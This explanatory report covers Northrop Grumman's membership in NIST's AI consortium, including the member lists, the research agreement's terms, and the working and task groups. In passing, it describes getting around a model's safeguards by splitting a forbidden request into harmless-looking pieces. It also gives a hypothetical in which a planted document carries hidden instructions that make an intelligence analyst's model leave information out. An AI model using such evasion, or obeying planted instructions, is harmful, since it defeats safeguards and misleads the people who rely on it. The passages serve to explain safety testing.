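# Northrop Grumman's membership in the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium

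## The consortium and Northrop Grumman's place on its member list

Northrop Grumman is one of the largest defense contractors in the United States. It builds the B-2 and B-21 bombers, satellites, and the Cygnus spacecraft that carries cargo to the International Space Station. It does much of this work as a prime contractor, meaning it contracts directly with the government instead of supplying parts to another company. *Defense Industrial Base Sector*, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) membership roll for the industry's councils, lists Northrop Grumman along with competitors such as Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Technologies.

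In February 2024, Northrop Grumman became one of the first members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), a research group run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for AI and many other technologies, and it does not regulate the companies that use them. Members normally sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal agency and an outside partner do research together. Much of the consortium's research supports the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), NIST's voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.

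Northrop Grumman was on the first member list and was still on the list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026. Several competitors, including Lockheed Martin, joined later.

### From the executive order to the first list

The consortium grew out of President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. The order gave NIST a long list of tasks, and NIST wanted outside help with them. On November 2, it published a call for members in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The call, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), also gave a second reason for the consortium: putting the AI RMF into practice required better ways to evaluate and validate AI systems than existed at the time.

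NIST opened membership to any organization that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. It listed 17 areas of expertise. Some were close to a defense company's everyday work, such as system design, human-AI teaming, and test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. Others, such as psychometrics and economic analysis, were far removed from that work. Members could also offer computing infrastructure, or space for visiting researchers and workshops.

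Applicants had to submit a letter of interest stating their intended role, their expertise and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities they would use. NIST told them to leave out proprietary information because it would not treat the letters' contents as confidential business material. It promised to select from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis and planned to start work once it had enough complete letters to cover the capabilities it needed, but no earlier than December 4, 2023.

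The first-come rule limits what one can infer from the list. NIST announced no scoring system or ranking of applicants. A company's name on the list is evidence that it applied and that NIST accepted it, but not that NIST compared Northrop Grumman with Lockheed Martin and preferred Northrop Grumman. A company's absence in February 2024 doesn't mean NIST rejected it, since it may not have applied or its letter may have arrived late.

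There was still plenty of competition for places. NIST reported more than 600 letters of interest in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), a page it updated until June 2025. The letters arrived between November 2, 2023, and January 15, 2024. The page misprints the first year as 2024, but the date of the Federal Register notice makes clear that it was 2023. NIST also held a workshop on November 17, 2023, from which it drew the consortium's five working groups, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *NIST introduces the leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

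Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on February 8, 2024. It had more than 200 members and belonged to the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. NIST called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet assembled. The consortium's priorities, taken from the executive order, were to develop guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), evaluating AI capabilities, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking AI-generated content.

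NIST's published list of the "inaugural cohort" has about 225 entries, equal to a little over a third of the 600 letters. One member, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, appears twice. The members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but also the New York Public Library, the National Retail Federation, the oil company BP and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. Northrop Grumman's entry, between NewsGuard and NVIDIA, is only its name. It is not among the five members labeled "Provisional Member", which include Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. The list has no column for what each member offered, who represented it or when it signed.

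### Later members and new names

The consortium kept growing through 2024. The trade magazine Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that year that GE Aerospace, which makes aircraft engines, had joined when there were already 280 members. General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), the computing and services arm of the defense contractor General Dynamics, announced on November 8 that it had joined. *GDIT joins NIST's AI Safety Consortium*, a report on the trade site Intelligence Community News, omits the year, but it must be 2024. The consortium had no members yet in November 2023, and the AI Safety Institute, which the report describes as the consortium's home, had been renamed by November 2025.

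The consortium had more than 290 members by its first in-person meeting in December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. NIST was not accepting new members then and expected to resume in 2025. In June 2025 it was still not accepting new letters, although organizations that had already sent one remained eligible, and it did not issue another call until May 29, 2026.

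In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST later renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium when it issued the new call for members, and shifted its emphasis to measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats both changes as part of one move away from "safety" as the organizing idea. The new names support that reading, but NIST also continued some of the earlier research and revived the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

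The 2026 call again had a first-come rule, but NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, added that the agency would screen and verify every applicant under its internal procedures before offering an agreement. Existing members did not need to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their CRADA. NIST sent drafts of the amendment to all original members whose agreements were still active. NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026.

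Another change of wording followed on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order was meant to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NASA's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), revised after the signing, gives the order's number as 14434. Agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, according to the Fox Business report *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The phrase can mislead, because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, whereas the government now applies it to AI in general.

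Within a day, on September 30, 2026, NIST changed the title of its general page on AI (NIST, 2017) to *Super intelligence*. But it did not make the change everywhere. The same page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework", and the member list of October 20 still has the heading "NIST AI Consortium Members".

### The two lists compared

The member lists from February 2024 and October 2026 are the best evidence of which defense companies belonged to the consortium, and when. Besides makers of weapons and aircraft, the comparison includes three companies that mainly sell software or services to the military and other agencies: Palantir, which makes data analysis software, and the contractors Booz Allen Hamilton and Science Applications International Corporation.

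| Company | February 2024 | October 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman | Listed | Listed as "Northrop Grumman Systems Corporation (NGSC)" |
| Palantir | Listed | Listed |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Listed | Not listed |
| Science Applications International Corporation | Listed | Not listed |
| Lockheed Martin | Not listed | Listed |
| RTX | Not listed | Listed |
| Boeing | Not listed | Listed |
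| General Dynamics | Not listed | Listed through General Dynamics Information Technology |
| GE Aerospace | Not listed | Listed as "GE Aerospace Research" |

Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon Technologies), Northrop Grumman, Boeing and General Dynamics are usually counted as the five biggest US prime contractors. Northrop Grumman was the only one of them in the inaugural cohort in 2024. By October 2026 all five were on the member list, General Dynamics through its information technology unit. L3Harris and Leidos, two other large contractors on CISA's roll, appear on neither the 2024 nor the 2026 list.

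Lockheed Martin therefore joined later and was not a founding member. Its exact joining date is not established, but the two lists show that it joined after the inaugural list came out in February 2024 and no later than October 20, 2026. The likelier times are during the consortium's growth in 2024, when GDIT and GE Aerospace joined, and after the call of May 2026. A date in between is also possible, because NIST kept earlier applicants eligible while it was refusing new letters. The same date range applies to RTX and Boeing.

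Booz Allen Hamilton and Science Applications left the consortium at some point in the same 32 months. Neither list gives reasons for departures. The list NIST updated in October 2026 has about 190 entries, including a few duplicates, down from more than 290 members in December 2024. Accenture, Bank of America, Databricks, Hugging Face, Pfizer and Princeton University were also inaugural members and are missing from the later list. Newcomers include Oracle, Cloudflare, the research organization MITRE and Elon Musk's AI company, which is listed as SpaceXAI. Matched by name, roughly 130 of the original members remain, or about three in five, so it was not unusual for Northrop Grumman to stay.

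The company's longer name in 2026 is probably a matter of bookkeeping, since NIST gives many members a fuller legal name on the later list than it did at the start. NVIDIA, for example, has become "NVIDIA Public Sector, Inc." and Thomson Reuters has become "West Publishing Corporation (Thomson Reuters)". Northrop Grumman Systems Corporation is a broad operating subsidiary of the parent company, so the entry does not show which division or laboratory takes part. The company's presence on the October list suggests that it signed the amendment NIST required of existing members, although the list does not record signatures.

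## What a member signed: the research agreement with NIST

The CRADA that Northrop Grumman signed is not public. The closest substitute is the template that NIST issued as a reference copy on December 15, 2023, eight weeks before it announced the first members. The template shows the terms NIST offered to members. Northrop Grumman's own copy would also name the people it assigned to the work, and it may contain changes the company negotiated. NIST (2024) did not label Northrop Grumman a provisional member on the inaugural list. That label presumably meant that a member's paperwork was incomplete, so the company had probably signed by then.

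### From the letter to the project team

A company's first step was to send NIST a letter of interest answering three questions, about role, expertise and technical capabilities. NIST still asks these questions. On its current application page, NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes, and an applicant that has not chosen a project team can type "UNKNOWN". The application is closer to an expression of interest than to a research proposal. NIST also warned applicants in 2023 that it might not use the products they proposed. Northrop Grumman's letter, if it became public, would therefore show what the company intended to do around the end of 2023, but might not reflect what it did afterwards.

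NIST has changed the expertise it asks for more than it has changed the questions. It listed 17 areas in 2023 and now lists 11. It dropped AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, socio-technical methods, red-teaming and human-AI teaming, and added security vulnerabilities. Red-teaming and human-AI teaming were natural headings for a defense contractor, but it could probably offer some of the same skills under security or TEVV, which is still on the list.

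NIST then invited the applicants it selected to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). A CRADA differs from the contracts that earn Northrop Grumman its revenue. The law that authorizes these agreements, section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, lets a federal laboratory give its partner staff time, equipment and the use of its facilities, but no money, so a member could not bill NIST for its engineers' hours.

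Someone with the authority to bind the company must sign the agreement. The company also names a project team and a principal investigator, who serves as its main contact for research. In its July 2026 FAQ, NIST said that the agreement must identify everyone who contributes, including temporary and informal participants and people who help with the research but never deal with NIST or another member. New team members cannot start work until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them. An engineer at a Northrop Grumman laboratory who ran a few simulations for a colleague on the project team would also have to be named.

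The template sets a fee of $1,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with annual revenue of more than $40 billion. The larger commitment is staff time, because a member must also make an intellectual contribution and NIST expects it to work in at least one working group. Members could presumably ask for the group they wanted, but NIST had the final say, so a contractor that joined to work on testing had no guarantee of a place in the testing group.

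The agreement runs to January 15, 2029, exactly five years after the period in which NIST received its first 600 letters. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the members' agreements were separate contracts with four years left to run, so NIST could later revise the consortium's purpose by amending them instead of recruiting everyone again. Few members can have had this in mind when they signed.

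### Secrets, results and inventions

Clauses 4.1 and 4.2 of the template cover proprietary information, which in practice means trade secrets and other confidential business information. By statute, section 3710a also forbids the government to disclose trade secrets, or confidential commercial or financial information, that it obtains from a partner under a CRADA. This is an improvement on the letter of interest, in which NIST promised no confidentiality.

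The statute restrains the government, however, not the other members of the consortium, which has more than 200 organizations. A defense company's competitors may be in the same working group, as may the AI companies that sell it software. The company has to decide before a meeting whether it needs to reveal a secret at all, because it can't take the information back if the protection turns out to be weaker than it thought.

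Under clause 4.5, members may not disclose the consortium's results before joint publication. This seems at odds with NIST's description of the work as "open and transparent", which stayed in its FAQ until at least June 2025. Most likely, the finished work is open and the drafts are not. For Northrop Grumman, the rule would prevent another member from publicizing half-finished test results, but it would also prevent the company from presenting a promising result to a customer before the rest of the group was ready to publish.

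Under clause 4.6, results from testing a specific model belong outside the consortium if they raise national security concerns. For example, members could develop a general method for checking whether a chatbot gives useful help to someone building a weapon, but a finding that a particular company's chatbot gave such help would not stay within the consortium. A defense contractor therefore could not assume that membership gave it access to the government's most sensitive findings about AI models. Its place on the member list also does not show that it took part in any classified testing.

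The template's treatment of inventions is probably its least attractive feature for a company that relies partly on patents. Clause 5.1 puts inventions from the consortium's work in the public domain, where anyone can use them without a license. CRADAs usually leave the partner with more rights. Under section 3710a, a company can normally keep title to an invention that its own employees make alone, and it gets an option on an exclusive license, within an agreed field, to inventions made with government staff. Those terms suit one company developing one product with a federal laboratory, but they would suit a measurement consortium badly, since a test method is of little use as a common standard if each user has to negotiate with the patent holder. The public domain rule avoids that problem, but it also gives a company a reason to keep its most valuable engineering out of the consortium's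 work.

Clause 7.6 deals with export controls, which apply to defense companies whether or not they join a consortium. The two most important sets of federal rules are the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and related technical data, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover many civilian goods and technologies with military uses. A company can "export" technical data without sending anything abroad, for example by showing controlled data to a foreign national in a conference room in Maryland.

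That is a practical problem because the consortium has foreign members. NIST encourages organizations outside the United States to apply, and its October 2026 list includes Queen Mary University of London and the University of Genova in Italy. American universities and AI companies also employ many foreign nationals. Clause 7.6 has no research exemption for members, so a contractor would have to check its material before sharing it with a group.

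### A hypothetical example: testing an autonomous aircraft

The following case is hypothetical. It describes no known contribution by Northrop Grumman or any other member.

Suppose a contractor builds an uncrewed aircraft that chooses its own landing path. Its engineers test the software by simulating thousands of landings. They change one condition at a time, such as crosswind, camera glare or a sensor failure, and record the point at which the aircraft first makes an unsafe choice. The company thinks this method could help test other autonomous systems, and it wants to contribute it along with some data.

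In its letter of interest, the company would describe the idea in general terms, since the letter has no protection. The CRADA would have to name the company's flight-test engineers and the analyst who prepares the data at the office. Once both sides had signed, NIST would assign the company to a group. The items the company could contribute to that group vary a good deal.

| Material | Who could see it | Cost or condition for the company |
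|---|---|---|
| General description of the test method | The working group, and later the public | It gives up any trade secret in the method |
| Simulated landings of a generic aircraft | The working group after an export review, and later the public | It loses control over reuse once the data are public |
| The company's simulation software | Nobody else, if the company runs the tests itself | If it does share the software, it relies on clauses 4.1 and 4.2 |
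| Flight records from a military program | Normally nobody in the group | It would need the military customer's approval and an export review, and classified records are out of the question |
| A dangerous weakness found in a specific AI model | People outside the consortium, under clause 4.6 | It could not work through the finding with the group |

The flight records would be the most realistic data and the hardest to share. Besides export law, a standard clause in Defense Department contracts bars the contractor, with narrow exceptions, from releasing even unclassified program information without written approval. The company also may not own all the rights to the data, because the government often acquires broad rights in data it pays a contractor to produce. The consortium's CRADA cannot override these restrictions, because it is an agreement with NIST and the Air Force is not a party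 to it.

The last row of the table is less certain than the others. NIST wrote its 2023 call with "the most capable foundation models" in mind, meaning large general-purpose systems like those behind chatbots. Clause 4.6 refers to specific models, and a contractor's landing software could count as one. But a contractor that found a serious flaw in its own military aircraft would report it to the military customer anyway, and have no reason to bring it to a working group first.

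If the company's engineer and a university researcher in the group invent a quicker way to find the dangerous crosswinds, the invention goes to the public domain under clause 5.1. A rival such as Boeing could use it the next day without paying. The company would do well to file for patents on its earlier inventions before it joins the work, to prevent later disputes over which ideas came out of the consortium.

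In return, other organizations would try the method on systems the company doesn't build, and might find faults in it. If NIST eventually recommended something similar, the company's staff would already know how to use it, while its rivals would have to learn. This modest commercial benefit doesn't depend on handing over military data. A contractor weighing these terms would most likely contribute people, general methods and artificial data.

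### Public statements and the 2026 amendment

The 2023 template also limited what members could say about belonging to the consortium. Clause 7.4 restricted the use of NIST's name in promotion. A company that sells to the government has an incentive to suggest that a federal standards agency has approved its products, and NIST wanted to prevent that. Clause 7.5 gave members one pre-approved statement they could use to announce their membership without asking permission each time.

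The rule tightened in 2026. In its July FAQ, NIST says the amended CRADA limits members' public statements about the consortium to a set text. A member may state that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish "a new measurement science" for AI. The text also includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service, and a reference to the two Federal Register notices. NIST adds that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" if a member goes beyond the text.

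Members may share posts about the consortium on social media only if NIST published the original. The only exception to the set text is an opinion article, which a member can draft and send to NIST for review by its public affairs office. On a strict reading, a member applying for a Pentagon contract could not add a sentence to its brochure about what it had achieved in a working group. GDIT's November 2024 announcement came before this rule, so it does not show what a contractor could publish now.

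If Northrop Grumman has published nothing about its consortium work since the amendment, the contract's restrictions are enough to explain why. The contract is a weaker explanation for a lack of publications in 2024 and 2025, when the older terms applied, although clause 4.5 kept unpublished results confidential even then.

NIST was somewhat inconsistent about whether existing members had to accept the amendment. In the Federal Register notice of May 29, 2026, NIST (2026) wrote that they "may be asked to sign amendments", but in its press release that day it wrote that they "must sign an amendment agreeing to the changes". The firmer wording fits NIST's next step, which was to send out the drafts. In the July FAQ, NIST told members not to sign a draft that named the wrong principal investigator and to ask for a corrected copy.

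The amendment's text does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether two important terms of the old template still apply. One is the $1,000 fee, which NIST's FAQ does not mention. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, advertises membership "with no cost to join", which is weak evidence that NIST abolished the fee. The phrase is not NIST's, and the site's summaries of unrelated notices on wood panels and shipping lanes include similar assurances about cost. The fee may well have survived, because an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change.

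The other is clause 4.6, which the FAQ does not cover either. According to PolicyRisk, the 2026 notice provides for separate national security research groups, which members could join only at NIST's discretion. That would preserve the old division between the consortium's ordinary work and its most sensitive work, but it does not settle whether clause 4.6 is still in force. Both could apply at once, since the 2023 clause sent certain test results out of the consortium, while the 2026 provision would let selected members do national security research in separate groups.

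## The working groups: their tasks, their results and the groups that replaced them

NIST divided the consortium's technical work among five working groups: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. These subjects came from Biden's executive order, which is a good guide to what each group had to help produce. In slides for the November 2023 workshop, NIST also gave members shared aims across the groups, which were to align the evaluation guidance with the red-teaming guidance, set up testbeds (shared environments for trying out AI systems), and lay the groundwork for later standards.

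### The five original groups

The order asked for a companion to the AI RMF covering generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST published it in July 2024 as the *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). The profile credits the Generative AI Public Working Group rather than the consortium's risk management group. The public group was a separate panel of volunteers that NIST set up in 2023, before the consortium existed, and NIST told the workshop that its experience with that group had shaped the consortium. The consortium's documented contribution was a later template for reporting how an organization uses the profile.

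Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. The order required a report on ways to trace where content came from, label it (by watermarking, for example) and detect it. It also had to cover ways to stop AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. NIST published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* in November 2024. Its subject matches the group's, but that is weak evidence that the group worked on it. A month later, NIST described the consortium's progress and listed synthetic content among the five areas of work, but mentioned no result for it.

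Capability evaluations measure what an AI system can do, particularly what a malicious user could do with it. The order called for guidance and benchmarks, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of areas where AI could cause harm. An evaluator might give a model a hundred flawed programs and score it on how many of the flaws it finds. A red team would look for ways around the model's safeguards, for instance by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and list the weaknesses to fix.

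The order did not require NIST's red-teaming guidelines to cover AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal term for systems used in intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. The red-teaming group was therefore not writing rules for the software inside a bomber, though a defense contractor could still use its methods.

The safety and security group covered "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. The order asked for guidelines on assessing and managing these models. NIST issued a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024, but here too the shared subject doesn't show what the group contributed.

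### The December 2024 meeting

The best evidence of the groups' own work comes from the consortium's first in-person meeting, at the University of Maryland. NIST dates it to December 7, 2024. An article from the AI auditing company BABL AI, *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024), gives December 3 and describes a hybrid event. The earlier date, a Tuesday, is more likely because December 7 was a Saturday, an unusual day for a federal agency to hold a meeting.

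Members presented work on three subjects. One was the voluntary reporting template for the *Generative AI Profile*, which covers a dozen risks, including "confabulation", when a model confidently states something false. With such a template, an organization could report how often its chatbot confabulated in tests and what it did about the problem, and others could compare those results with their own. The members presented findings on how this sharing could work, but NIST did not announce a finished template.

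Another presentation, on chemical and biological misuse, covered capability assessment, threat modeling and evaluation methodology. A capability assessment might show that a model can answer hard questions about viruses. Threat modeling means working out who would use those answers and which step of making a weapon those answers would make easier, since a person with good textbook knowledge may still fail in the laboratory. Evaluation methodology concerns whether the test supports the conclusion drawn from it.

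The remaining work dealt with safeguards against deliberate misuse, including misuse of models "deployed as a service", which developers run on their own computers and customers use over the internet. This setup lets developers filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. They lose most of those options once people can download the model. Members presented assessments of the remaining difficulties and next steps.

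This was fairly early work, as the consortium was only ten months old. NIST did not name the members who presented, so its account does not show what any one company did. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who attended for BABL AI, called the consortium "a persistent space for outside organizations to collaborate" but noted that agreeing on effective practices for general-purpose AI was complex. A company's public relations post is not a neutral source, but it confirms that outside members took part in the discussions.

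### The interruption

There is almost no public information about the consortium after that meeting. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been unclear what the organization was doing. The members' agreement kept results confidential before joint publication, which could partly explain the lack of records. But NIST's documents also suggest that work had largely stopped.

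In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended more than 90 policies. One was for NIST to convene the consortium to develop a new measurement science for AI. NIST created a web page for new applications on December 19, 2025, but its slides for an advisory committee on March 27, 2026 still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future plans (NIST, 2026). The slides also mention the consortium as an item in the Action Plan and as a contract covering more than 290 organizations. They give detailed updates on other AI projects but describe no current research by the consortium.

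In its notice of May 29, 2026, however, NIST described the consortium's research activities as "ongoing", though in its July FAQ it expected them to "resume in earnest" in August. Both statements could be true if a few members kept working while most groups were idle. The FAQ's wording is harder to explain if all five groups had carried on as before, and the restart of the chemical and biological group shows that at least one had stopped. Whether and when the others stopped is not public.

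NIST continued its other AI work in the meantime. It issued draft guidelines for automated evaluations, published work on statistical methods and on monitoring AI systems after release, and tested how easily attackers could hijack AI agents. It also asked the public about securing agents and received about 400 submissions, so it could evidently get outside advice without the consortium.

### The notice of May 2026

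Biden's order was no longer in force, so in the Federal Register notice NIST cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to AI, and the Action Plan as the consortium's new policy basis. NIST said it would accept applications continuously and review them about twice a year, starting the first review within 60 days.

According to PolicyRisk, the notice names these focus areas:

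- chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and privacy engineering
- healthcare, energy, agriculture and communication
- law enforcement and forensic science
- high-security AI data centers
- authentication of digital content
- monitoring after deployment, automation and evaluation methods

According to its application page, NIST chose some of the new groups' topics to match "current domestic priorities" and others because the measurement methods would be useful in many fields. High-security data centers are the topic closest to defense, which is not listed separately. The Action Plan assigns the technical standards for these centers to the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST. In March, NIST planned to compare existing data center standards with the needs of AI and then draft a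 baseline standard, with stricter additions for sites that need more security.

The separate groups for national security research will exist only if NIST and eligible members do such work, and participants will have to meet additional security requirements. NIST put off setting the requirements for classified work until after the launch. A defense contractor with cleared staff and secure buildings would be an obvious candidate for these groups, but the notice does not show that any of them exist.

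NIST already had another group for sensitive testing, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, led by CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute. Its listed members in March 2026 were all government bodies, including the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department. This is consistent with the old rule in clause 4.6 of the members' agreement, under which sensitive test results went outside the consortium.

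### The six task groups

Six task groups replaced the five working groups. Most build on projects that NIST or another agency had started elsewhere.

| Task group | What it is to produce | Earlier work on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | Material for a standard on testing AI systems | NIST's outline of July 2025 |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Support for a tool kit to assess AI's risks and impacts | NIST's program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) |
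| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A prioritized account of gaps and open questions in evaluation | None named |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with the weaknesses of language models | An intelligence research program of the same name |
| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | NIST's draft on public documentation |
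| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared insights on evaluation methods | A group in the original consortium |

NIST promised in May to continue "some" of the consortium's previous work, and in July to continue "much" of it. It expressly described only the chemical and biological group as a restart. Red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have groups of their own, although BENGAL will study attacks on language models and the notice's focus areas include authenticating digital content. Risk assessment continues in the annotation group. "Annotation" here probably means having people label AI outputs, for example as misleading or harmful, so that evaluators can count the failures and check whether different people give the same labels.

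#### Standards for testing

The TEVV group's work is probably the closest to a defense contractor's ordinary engineering. NIST (2026) put testing first among four priorities for its Information Technology Laboratory in slides from March 6. In the earlier example of an aircraft that chooses its own landing path, verification would check whether the software follows a written requirement, such as abandoning the landing above a certain wind speed. Validation would check whether the aircraft suits the runways and weather its operators face. Software can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements left something out.

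A "zero draft" is an early version of a standard that NIST prepares before a standards body takes over. NIST collects suggestions, writes a draft, revises it after comments and submits it to the body as a proposal. The body may reject the proposal, and if it accepts, NIST expects the text to change again during the formal process. Even a successful task group would therefore produce a proposal for a voluntary standard, which companies would have to follow only if a law or a customer's contract required it. The Pentagon could write such a standard into its contracts, but NIST's plan doesn't require that.

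NIST began the zero drafts project in March 2025, during the consortium's quiet period. It chose testing and documentation as the first two topics based on "community feedback", according to a NIST bulletin, but that phrase is too broad to show that the feedback came from the consortium. The new task groups have apparently taken over both topics.

NIST's July 2025 *Outline* of the testing standard puts specific test methods in an appendix because they vary so much and some are immature. The main text would be general, so a contractor's detailed method for testing aircraft software would at best be one example among many. But NIST also asked how the standard would fit with existing international guidance and with testing practices in particular sectors and outside AI. Defense companies have long tested complex systems under military rules, and could answer the question about testing practices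 better than most members.

Work on documentation has moved faster than work on the testing standard, which was still an outline in August 2026, more than a year after NIST published the outline. On July 31, 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, reported that NIST had released *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* for comment until September 16. ANSI (2026) describes it as the first document from the project, with templates for datasets and models. The task group's assignment also includes whole AI systems and the tests performed on them.

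#### BENGAL and intelligence analysis

BENGAL is the group most directly connected to national security. NIST will run it with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies and already had a program called BENGAL. The aim is to let intelligence analysts use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with confidence. NIST lists four problems: misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.

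If an analyst asks a model to summarize fifty reports about a port, the model might repeat a false rumor from one report as fact, or wrongly conclude that two ships with similar names are the same ship. It might include an informant's name in a summary for readers who aren't cleared to see it. An adversary could also plant a document with hidden instructions that make the model leave a certain cargo out of its answer. If the analyst had to check all fifty reports by hand, the model would save little time, which is presumably why NIST wants "scalable" solutions.

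The group's title and agenda fit awkwardly with the administration's other instructions to NIST. The Action Plan directed the agency to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF, yet misinformation is first on BENGAL's list and "bias" is in its name. The most likely explanation is that IARPA chose the name earlier and that intelligence agencies need to keep false information out of their analysis, regardless of domestic politics.

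NIST has not explained how the consortium's BENGAL group will divide its work with IARPA's program, or whether members will handle classified material. The group is included among the ordinary task groups, which suggests that at least some of its work will be unclassified. For example, a contractor could contribute test questions based on invented reports without revealing how a real agency works.

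### Results since August 2026

NIST has published several relevant drafts since the planned restart, but there is no clear evidence that the task groups wrote them. In August it issued a draft of the *TEVV-Athlon Framework*, a four-stage method that organizations can use to design their own AI tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with one-size-fits-all tests. The consortium was due to restart that same month, so NIST must have done most of the work on the draft before then.

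A later candidate is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced a draft on November 24 and invited comments until February 22. "Uplift" usually means how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Measuring uplift is central to testing for chemical and biological misuse, so the restarted task group would have good reason to study the draft. NIST attributes the request for comments to "CAISSI", apparently CAISI's new abbreviation after the September order on "Super Intelligence".

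The task groups may have done work that outsiders cannot see, because NIST promises the full list of consortium activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members.

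## What defense contractors brought, and what is known of Northrop Grumman's part

NIST has not published a list of what each member contributed to the consortium. The public evidence about defense contractors comes mainly from their own statements, their comments on other NIST projects and a Commerce Department press release. It shows that Northrop Grumman had relevant expertise, advised NIST on AI risk in 2022 and attended a roundtable when the consortium launched, but not which working group the company joined, who represented it or what work it did.

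### Northrop Grumman's AI testing and governance

Northrop Grumman's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a document for shareholders voting at the annual meeting, describes how the company manages AI. The company says it has used AI in its operations and products for more than 40 years. Its five principles are that AI systems should be human-centered, secure, accountable, robust and ethical. The company commits to testing AI for accuracy and managing the risks it identifies under the "robust" principle, and aims to document its AI thoroughly enough to meet applicable standards under the "accountable" principle.

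A company-wide board reviews high-risk uses of AI. The company's business sectors have their own reviews for "mission applications", which presumably means AI in the products and services it supplies to the military. All employees must take AI training every year. The account describes procedures but gives no results, such as how many proposals the board has turned down or how a system performed in a test.

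Northrop Grumman's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, an undated web page, credits the company's AI principles to the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The page is probably older than the 2026 proxy statement, because it uses the name "Department of Defense" and the proxy statement uses "Department of War". The Pentagon's principles call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Northrop Grumman's current list overlaps with them, but it has a separate principle for security and none specifically for equity.

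The company described some of its tools in Ethisphere's *Delivering the Promise of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, an article on a business ethics site. It was using governance software from the startup Credo AI and extending its "DevSecOps" process, in which programmers check security throughout development, to automate and record the testing, deployment and monitoring of AI. Defense Advancement's *Northrop Grumman AI Development Aligns with U.S. DoD Ethics Principles* names Carnegie Mellon University as another partner.

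One purpose of this record-keeping, according to Northrop Grumman's *AI Ethics*, is to give military customers "auditable evidence" that they can use a model safely and ethically. The records might show which version of a model passed a test and what data the engineers used, so a reviewer could repeat the test after an accident.

Northrop Grumman also has long experience with products that are hard to test. Its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, warns investors that its products "cannot be tested and proven in all situations" and that unforeseen problems can lead to deaths. The warning covers the whole business, including spacecraft that nobody can reach for repairs. The company also makes uncrewed autonomous aircraft, including the Triton, which monitors large areas of ocean for the US Navy. Experience with such machines is relevant to testing AI, although the report does not describe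 how the company tests their software.

Much of that experience is secret. Classified programs make up about 40% of the company's aircraft business and 45% of its space business, and the government prohibits the company from discussing their details publicly. Northrop Grumman therefore probably knows more about testing than it has published or could share with a working group.

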